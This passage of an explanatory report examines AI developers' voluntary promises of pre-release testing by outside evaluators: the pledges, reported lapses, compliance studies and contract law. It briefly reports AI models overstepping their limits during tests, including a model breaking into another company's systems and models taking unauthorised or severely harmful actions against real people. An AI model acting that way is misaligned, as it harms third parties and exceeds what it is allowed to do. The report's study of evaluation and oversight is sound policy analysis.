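# Enforcing AI developers' voluntary promises of pre-release testing by outside evaluators

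## What have AI developers promised outside testers?

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release, such as whether a model can break into computer systems or give useful help with a biological weapon. Since 2023 the largest developers have also told governments, and sometimes private organisations, that outsiders may run such tests. Such a statement is a testing promise, whether it appears in a signed memorandum, a summit declaration or a post on the company's website. The promises are voluntary and hardly any of them names a penalty, so it is often unclear who can act when a developer breaks one. The hardest case is when testing would not have changed the model or its release date. How far the law can help depends a good deal on what the developers promised, and their written promises commit them to much less than the accompanying speeches suggested.

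### Who the testers are and what they get

An outside evaluator tests a developer's models and is independent of that developer. Two of the best known are government bodies. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it still lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026. By November, after the agreements described below, it had been renamed again, to CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described its staff reporting informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about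 its political independence.

Private evaluators include non-profits such as METR and companies such as Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills. They have no official powers and see an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

Pre-release access means that the evaluator can use the model, or a near-final version of it, before customers or the public can. What the evaluator learns depends on the version and its safeguards. An early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, may behave very differently from the product. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and often add classifiers, separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. Testing with these safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could get from the model, while testing with them off shows what it could do for someone who bypassed them. Both are worth knowing, but governments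 tend to want the second. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Time and computing power matter just as much. Many current tests have a model work on a task for hours, and testers repeat the task many times because the results vary. Someone also has to connect the model to the test software, fix what breaks and read the logs. An evaluator with only two days or a low cap on usage can probably run little beyond its existing tests.

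Expertise, reputation and government pressure give developers reasons to agree to outside testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the US AI Safety Institute's knowledge helped the company to "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment" (FedScoop, *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*). Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said in a release that rigorous testing is essential to trust in advanced AI (Fox Business, *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*). De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suspects that the companies comply with Washington because they have concluded that resisting would hurt them more.

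Developers' reasons to refuse outside testing are mostly commercial. Testing can delay a launch when a few weeks matter competitively, it exposes trade secrets, and it can produce an embarrassing report on launch day. Tests also go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model unintended internet access during a test, and the model then broke into another company's systems. In AISI's own tests in July 2026, with internet access on and key classifiers off, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. A developer may also prefer one government to another. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic might keep new models from AISI.

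### The White House commitments of 2023

The first public promises came in July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out how it fails or how people could misuse it.

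The commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. They don't cover a model that only matches a rival's, however dangerous both may be. In September 2023 a second group of companies signed a different version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. This version applies to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one, so a company well behind the leaders takes on duties each time it surpasses its own best model. Apple signed up later, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

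In the September text, the companies promise to develop a red-teaming regime, "including drawing on independent domain experts", for all major public releases within scope. A developer could claim to have kept this promise after hiring three biologists for an afternoon, because the companies don't specify who will do the testing, how many days it will last or which version of the model will be tested. Within days, Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it was unclear whether external experts would test the model just before deployment or an earlier version that might still change. They also found no explanation of how the results would affect the decision to release.

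The commitments give the experts no right to publish. The companies promise to publish their own reports, covering the safety evaluations they conducted and the results of adversarial testing, but may leave out dangerous details. They "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. Several American states have now passed laws on frontier models, so the promises may already have expired. The commitments include no penalties and no procedure for complaints.

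### The dispute over Bletchley

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. People have disputed what the companies agreed to there ever since, because the government described it in two different ways on the same day.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave the strong version of the promise. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he said that like-minded governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". Listeners would have concluded that the companies had promised the UK early access.

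Only the weaker version of the promise has detailed text. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the chair's summary of a session that included ten developers: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests of next-generation models, and "acknowledged" that someone should rigorously assess the risks before and after deployment. The summary doesn't commit any company to hand over a model. It gives governments the job of ensuring that external evaluations happen, chiefly for models "developed within their countries", which for most of the ten companies means the United States. The UK government's press release falls between the weaker and stronger versions, describing an agreed "plan" for testing before and after deployment.

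The companies probably did say something encouraging to Sunak in private, since the speech publicly thanked them for it and some access already existed. But no text of a separate agreement has come to light, and the chair's summary contains no term about access. A later critic can therefore fairly accuse a developer of going back on the spirit of Bletchley, but not of breaking a specific term.

### What the companies signed in Seoul

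At the next summit, in May 2024, sixteen companies made more formal promises by agreeing to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as China's Zhipu.ai and the Emirati firm G42. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025.

Each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework, its own rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. The companies also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Their commitments on outside testers were much more guarded. Under the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a risk assessment should consider "results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate",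 with independent evaluators and home governments as examples of external evaluators. Each company decides what is appropriate. The signatories also promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing risks. A developer could keep that promise by truthfully stating that nobody outside the company had seen the model.

The preamble has a firmer phrase, in which the companies affirm their commitment to current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. The phrase carries over the White House language of 2023 and is equally vague about who tests what and when. The companies also define "home government" as the government of the country where they are headquartered, so for a Californian developer AISI is at most one of the "other bodies" its own government may deem appropriate.

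The second of the document's three headings is that organisations "are accountable", which each company is to achieve by developing its own internal governance framework. The companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except for information that is sensitive or would increase risk. They also reserve the right to change their approach if they give reasons publicly. The commitments on their own therefore give a disappointed evaluator very little recourse. Their lasting importance is that they produced the safety frameworks, in which companies can make more definite promises and to which some newer AI laws attach duties.

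### The agreements with the US government

The first promises of access to a named tester came on 29 August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intended cooperation that is usually not legally binding, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes these two as non-binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, which summarises the memoranda but does not reproduce them, each establishes "the framework" for the institute to receive access to "major new models" from the company "prior to and following their public release".

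The agreement goes well beyond the Seoul commitments because it identifies who should give access, who should receive it and by when. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, read it as a promise, welcoming an agreement "for pre-release testing of our future models" in a post quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. NIST's summary doesn't say how long before release access must begin, so one day would count as "prior to" release, and somebody must decide which new models are major. The institute and its British partner planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, but NIST mentions no power to delay a launch and no right to publish the findings.

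On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their 2024 agreements within two years to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST says the agreements "enable government evaluation of AI models before they are publicly available", as well as later assessments and research. They also allow testing in classified environments, and the parties drafted them to be flexible. Flexibility is sensible when the technology changes every few months, but it also makes a breach harder to prove because looser terms permit more conduct.

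Developers' record under these agreements is better than the wording. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, so developers evidently do hand models over without a legal duty to do so. But outsiders cannot tell from that count how many models should have gone to CAISI and did not, or how long the testers had with each model they evaluated.

### The executive order and the framework nobody can read

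On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it he instructs officials to design a framework through which developers "would be able to" give the government access to "covered frontier models". The framework is voluntary, although people sometimes wrongly describe the order as requiring 30 days of government testing. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.

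The government gets access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to share it with other "trusted partners". Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government only a few hours would meet the wording. The period is counted back from the release to those partners, which may come well before the public launch. Access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Nothing in the section on testing authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States "or any other person", so a member of the public could not use it to sue a developer that skipped the review.

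Officials finished the framework by their deadline, but on 3 August the White House would not reveal what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The known details come from leaks. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing several people briefed at the White House, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but not open models, which anyone can download. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited employee access.

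According to Nolan, the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, so they probably made some kind of promise, but its content is unclear. In September Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House had not let the companies scan or photograph the final document, and that they were essentially working from memory. "State-of-the-art" and "national security risk" had no clear definitions. De Mooy points out that it is also unsettled when the 30 days begin and what happens when they run out. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told CAISI, days after the order, to stop publishing its assessments of models. An outsider who suspected a breach would not know what the developer had agreed to, whether the model was covered, or what the testers had found.

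Developers still can't safely ignore Washington. De Mooy notes that in the summer of 2026 the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in a restricted form for two weeks. The government can penalize developers through other powers, but those powers don't help private evaluators.

### Does the Joint Commitment promise access?

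The latest pledge is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general.

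The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits" at length. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. In the third layer, the company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A committee of independent directors will oversee all of this. The accord does not promise outsiders access to models before release.

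That is an assessment of the company's controls, not a test of the model. An auditor could read the procedures, inspect the logs, check that the alarms work, and give a clean report without using an unreleased model. A company could satisfy the third layer by letting an evaluator test each new model before launch, and some may, but the wording does not require this or set a deadline for the assessment. Each company also picks its own auditor, as Londono (2026) observes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, and the auditor reports to the board committee. The commitment does not promise the public access to the result.

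Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. The signatories did accept in the text that it may make sense to write the steps into law over time.

The table sets out the terms of each pledge as far as the public can know them.

| Pledge | Who promised whom | Models | Time for testing | Tester's right to publish | Stated result of a breach |
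|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Seven companies, through the US government | Those beyond the whole industry's frontier | None stated | None; companies publish their own reports | None |
| White House, September 2023 | A second group of companies, through the US government | Those beyond the company's own best | None stated | None; companies publish their own reports | None |
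| Bletchley, November 2023 | No promise of access in the text; Sunak announced one to the UK | "Next generation" models | None stated | None; governments plan to share results with each other | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, through the UK and South Korea | Frontier models | None stated; outside tests "as appropriate" | None; companies explain outsiders' role, "if at all" | None |
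| US memoranda, August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI to the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI | "Major new models" | Before and after release, no minimum announced | None announced | None announced; not legally binding |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to CAISI | Frontier models | Before and after release, no minimum announced | None announced | None announced |
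| Framework under the June 2026 order | Companies at the August meeting to the US government | Closed, state-of-the-art, risky to national security (leaked) | Up to 30 days | Nondisclosure rules apply | Undefined; the order itself gives nobody a right to sue |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Six companies, with President Trump | Frontier models, but the audit is of controls | None stated | None; auditors report to the board | "Morally binding" |

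### A hypothetical broken promise

No pledge in the table combines a fixed number of days with a right to publish, but a private agreement can. The following hypothetical case uses such an agreement to test the law, because its definite terms leave no doubt that the developer broke its promise.

A developer promises a non-profit evaluator 21 days with a near-final version of its next model and the right to publish what it finds. The evaluator, which is not paid, spends $150,000 on staff time and on building tests for this model to prepare. The developer then gives it only 2 days and releases the model on the date it had originally planned. The evaluator can reuse $90,000 worth of its work on other models, but the remaining $60,000 is wasted. After the release, other testers examine the model thoroughly and find nothing that would have delayed it.

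The developer clearly broke its promise, because it provided only 2 of the 21 days. The evaluator lost money and could not publish its report, so customers chose the model without it. But if the developer had kept its promise to the letter, the same model would have reached the same customers on the same morning, and the developer will say so to anyone who complains.

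## How often have the promises been broken, and how does anyone find out?

Nobody knows how often developers have broken their testing promises. Most of the cases that became public involve AISI, because British politicians advertised its early access to new models and journalists then checked whether AISI had received it. The best-documented cases involve several developers in early 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. Each time, a developer did less than people expected, but showing that the developer broke a written promise is much harder.

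### Politico's report of April 2024

The expectation of early access is older than the Bletchley summit. In June 2023 Sunak said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would offer new models to UK researchers early, according to Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. His Bletchley speech seemed to extend the offer to more companies. Outside researchers believed in the promise, but they differed on which companies had made it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies committed to giving AISI pre-release access.

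In April 2024 Politico reported that AISI had not received most of this access. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the story as saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to share models with AISI before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. The case against Anthropic was the clearest, since it had already released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving AISI any time to test it. Politico criticised OpenAI and Meta because they were about to release new models that AISI had not yet received. The summary left out that these two companies still had time to share them.

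The companies gave reasons for not sharing. Jack Clark of Anthropic called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules, and Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, said Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. People at other developers worried about leaks of trade secrets and slower launches. None of them is on record denying that there had been a promise, which is some evidence that they had made one, although they may not have wanted to contradict a prime minister in public.

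Insiders reportedly disputed the facts too. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had already said in a February 2024 progress report that it "began pre-deployment testing of advanced AI systems", which is consistent with Politico's account if all the models came from Google. But according to second-hand accounts that circulated online, people at AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic privately called the story very wrong and said that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models early. They reportedly could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret. Politico's four sources were unnamed too, so outsiders had no good way to choose between the two versions. The part about Claude 3 looks solid, because Clark said on the record that Anthropic and AISI were still working out how such testing might be done.

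This did not breach the Bletchley text, which contains no term about access. If Sunak was accurately describing a promise the companies had made to him, Anthropic broke it when it released Claude 3, but OpenAI and Meta had not yet broken it when Politico published its article.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The next dispute began when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. Google announced that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major releases that went beyond the state of the art. Google did not answer when journalists asked whether government bodies such as AISI had tested the model. About three weeks after the release, it published a six-page card, which one governance expert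 called "meager", according to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments.

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They relied mainly on the Seoul commitments and asked Google for a specific timeline for publishing safety reports on future models. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The spokesperson did not say when those checks took place, but Google also told the magazine that it had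 shared Gemini 2.5 with AISI only after the model's release in March. It named three private firms, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, among its other outside testers.

Google called the March version "experimental", and Fortune described it as a "preview". A developer can argue that such a version is not the real release, so tests done before it drops the label still count as pre-release. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported a worry among civil society groups that Google DeepMind was failing in its commitments "through a novel way to release new models". The defence is weak if early testing is meant to find dangers before the public can use a model, because the public, including anyone who wanted help with a cyberattack, could already use the March version.

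Whether Google broke a promise depends on which promise the critic means. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text required it to give AISI the model. The lawmakers had a stronger case about the report. Google said the model outperformed its competitors', so it almost certainly fell within the White House commitments, and the company owed the public a report on its safety tests. But the White House text gives no deadline for publication. Google could say that it had missed no agreed deadline, though that is a weak defense when people were already using the model. Some critics objected to the delay mainly because they saw it as a sign that Google had not finished its safety testing before release.

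Journalists noticed the missing card because its absence was public. The missing test was not visible to outsiders, and the public learned about it from Google five months later.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

By 2026 Anthropic, the clearest case in Politico's story, had become one of AISI's closest partners. In September 2025 it said that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, and that they had used these to look for ways around its safeguards. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that their findings led Anthropic to change its defences. When Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside America to receive it for safety testing, and AISI published its findings six days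 later (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that AISI had used both Mythos and the related model Fable before release.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for selected US organisations only. The public got Fable 5.1, the same underlying model with more of its abilities blocked. The Financial Times reported that the UK's AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American bodies had. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this a "worrying precedent", and the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute relying on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth".

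Anthropic did not explain itself, saying in its launch announcement only that it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked it to leave AISI out but had no confirmation at that point, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language account of the newspaper's story, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

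The suspicion soon grew much stronger. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior American official as saying that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That policy would have covered Mythos 5.1. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, so either American testers had already finished with Astra or the policy was not applied to every model. Anthropic declined to comment and the White House did not reply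 to reporters. American pressure probably kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but nobody involved has confirmed it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give AISI early access to their models without trouble from Washington (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)).

No published document obliges Anthropic to give AISI any model, and AISI's access has always been voluntary, so there was no breach of the public wording. A private agreement between them may promise more, but it may also excuse a developer that follows a request from its own government. AISI did lose access that had become regular enough for a minister to boast about it in Parliament.

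Nobody can now say what AISI would have found if it had tested Mythos 5.1 in August. Anthropic's own assessment was that the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, so it looked safer than the model AISI had been allowed to test. But AISI's earlier work had led Anthropic to change its safeguards, so another round of tests might have done so too. Ticong points out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix them before launch.

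People inside the British government told reporters about this episode. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, then acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models representing "industry-wide capability jumps" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*).

### Was Mythos 5.1 really the first?

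The Financial Times described Mythos 5.1 as the first major model that a developer had kept from AISI before launch. That is wrong if, as Google told TIME, AISI did not get Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, since Google ranked that model above its competitors. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports more narrowly that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Gemini does not contradict that claim, but Claude 3 does, because Anthropic released it four months after AISI's launch without AISI testing it first.

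The sources are consistent if "first" means the first time a developer that had been giving AISI its top models stopped. Mythos 5.1 is the first publicly known case of this. Claude 3 came out before Anthropic and AISI had settled how to work together, and Google did hand over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but too late. The officials who spoke to the Financial Times may have meant something like this, but they may also know of other cases or be wrong about the history. Outsiders can't check because they have no list of AISI's tests.

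### What the compliance scores measure

Individual scandals are a poor guide to how often developers keep their promises, because reporters write about the failures. The most systematic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the commitments' own wording, and relied on evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

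The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%, while Apple, which signed last, scored 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

The 34.4% average for "third-party reporting", on which eight companies scored zero, covers bug bounties, the rewards companies offer to outsiders who report flaws. It does not measure outside testing, because a company can run an excellent bounty scheme without ever showing an unreleased model to an evaluator.

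Two other indicators come closer to the testing promise, but they are still weak evidence about pre-release access. The first covers red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that theirs covered every risk the commitments list. It doesn't measure how much of the work outsiders did. The second covers sharing information with government. Again only OpenAI and Anthropic got a point, for an average of 12.5%, and they earned it by signing their 2024 memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. A developer that signed such a memorandum and then gave the testers one afternoon would have scored the same. Google got no point, though it was the only developer Politico had credited with giving AISI early access.

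These oddities come from the method, which rewards disclosure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may score too low because it kept a commitment but published no evidence of it. They also gave credit for fairly minimal steps where the wording was vague, which pushes scores up. The 53.3% is best read as a measure of how much companies had shown the public, and it does not mean that they broke 47% of their promises.

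Journalists ran into the same problem in an earlier check. In July 2024, a year after the first commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which might be a precursor to self-copying. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said of the companies claiming thorough red-teaming that "we don't know exactly what they are testing for".

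### Is there a count for 2026?

There seems to be no public count of how many frontier models outside evaluators tested before release in 2026, or of how many days they had to test them. CAISI's running total combines released and unreleased models, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

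Britain doesn't publish a list either. In January 2026 a parliamentary question assumed that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The available record is partial and comes from statements and leaks.

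| Model | Release | Did AISI have it before release? | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | No | Politico's sources; Anthropic's comments |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | No, only afterwards | Google, answering TIME |
| Gemini 3 | Late 2025 | Yes | Already known when the parliamentary question was asked |
| Mythos, first version | April 2026 | Yes | AISI published its results |
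| Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | A minister in the House of Lords |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes | The UK Cabinet Office |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No | Officials talking to the Financial Times, then AISI's director |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | Reportedly not | Politico's sources |

The table is too short and haphazard to give a rate of broken promises. In 2026 the British government volunteered good news, but bad news came from leaks. The government would not discuss access in January, yet its spokespeople readily mentioned GPT-6 Astra when reporters asked about Mythos 5.1. If AISI never received a model and nobody leaked that fact, the model would not appear in the table. There are also no public figures for how long AISI had with the models it did test, so the table does not distinguish a developer that gave it two days from one that gave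 it two months.

### Why a breach is hard to prove

Proving a breach requires knowing what the developer promised and what it then did, and the public seldom knows either. AISI's arrangements are no more public than the CAISI agreements or the White House framework. The news stories of September 2026 would have read the same whether Anthropic had signed a document in 2025 promising AISI access to every new Mythos model or one promising it nothing.

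Even when a promise of "pre-release access" is public, the developer can choose the release date afterwards if the promise doesn't define "release". Gemini 2.5 Pro was publicly available while Google still called it experimental. Mythos 5.1 was available to approved American organisations but not to the general public. If AISI had received it two weeks after that launch, Anthropic could reasonably have said that testing came before general release, and a critic could reasonably have replied that customers were already using the model.

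Confidentiality keeps the people who know the facts from sharing them. Developers have good reasons to hide unannounced models, since competitors could learn from the details and attackers could prepare. But the same secrecy protects a developer that has broken its promise. It can also hurt a developer that has kept its promise. The insiders who thought Politico had treated their employers unfairly in 2024 could not share the evidence that would have cleared the companies.

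An evaluator that does know of a breach also has much to lose by saying so. Its work depends on access to the developer's next model, and the Associated Press observed in November 2026 that developers can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, British officials voiced their alarm anonymously, while the Cabinet Office said publicly that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". AISI did not publicly accuse a developer of breaking a promise in any of the three episodes. Its restraint is understandable, because a public dispute might have led the developer to withhold its next model too.

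Parliament has struggled to overcome these obstacles. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, complained to AISI that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). In November the committee asked Anthropic for the full version of a report by METR on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had given METR internal data for the study and had redacted commercially sensitive parts of the result. Anthropic refused the request, and White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, conceded on its behalf that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, 4 December, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. The exchange did not concern a testing promise, but it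 shows how little a committee can check when the developer decides what to disclose.

In the running example, the evaluator, unlike the public, can easily tell that the developer broke its promise, because it was promised 21 days of access in writing and got 2. It still has to decide whether complaining is worth the risk of losing access to the developer's future models, and a confidentiality clause might forbid it to say when its access began. Customers would have even less information, since the developer could truthfully write in the system card that an independent evaluator had tested the model before release.

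## Is a testing promise a binding contract?

Whether the evaluator in the running example can sue depends partly on whether the developer's promise was a contract. A signed agreement with a private evaluator probably is one. The public pledges and the published government memoranda almost certainly aren't, and a developer's own policy rarely is.

A developer that owes 21 days of access and gives 2 has broken its contract, even if the tests would have found nothing and the release would have been the same. Whether the release would have changed matters later, when a court decides damages.

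### What courts look for

American contract law is mostly state law. Judges in most states draw on the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. English judges work mainly from earlier cases. Judges in both countries consider whether the parties intended to be bound, whether each gave something, whether the terms are definite, and whether the promisor kept the power to change its mind.

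To decide whether parties intended to make a contract, a court asks how a reasonable person would have understood their words and conduct. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Virginia's highest court enforced a contract to sell a farm, written on the back of a restaurant bill, although the seller insisted he had been joking. Under section 21 of the Restatement, the parties don't need to think about legal consequences, but a clear statement that they want none may prevent a contract. English courts presume that businesses intend their agreements to be binding, but businesses can opt out. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), a paper manufacturer and its American distributor had declared that their arrangement was not a legal agreement, and the House of Lords held that the arrangement was not a binding contract.

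Consideration is whatever the promisor asks for and gets in exchange for the promise. It can be small or odd. New York's highest court held in *Hamer v. Sidway* (1891) that a nephew had earned the $5,000 his uncle promised him for giving up drink, tobacco, swearing and gambling until he was 21. In *Chappell v Nestlé* (1960), the House of Lords counted used chocolate wrappers as part of the price of a record, even though Nestlé threw the wrappers away. A promise made for nothing in return normally lacks consideration.

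The terms must also be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them and what remedy to give, according to section 33 of the Restatement. In *Academy Chicago Publishers v. Cheever* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to enforce a publisher's agreement with John Cheever's widow for a book of his stories because the parties had not settled how many stories the book would contain, who would choose them or when she had to deliver them.

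Finally, a promise to do something "if we see fit" is what lawyers call illusory, because nobody could ever break it. Courts sometimes enforce such promises by adding a duty of good faith. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), New York's highest court decided that a fashion designer's exclusive agent had implicitly promised to make reasonable efforts to sell her endorsements, although the contract didn't say so. But courts can add such a duty only if the parties have made a real bargain.

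### Public pledges

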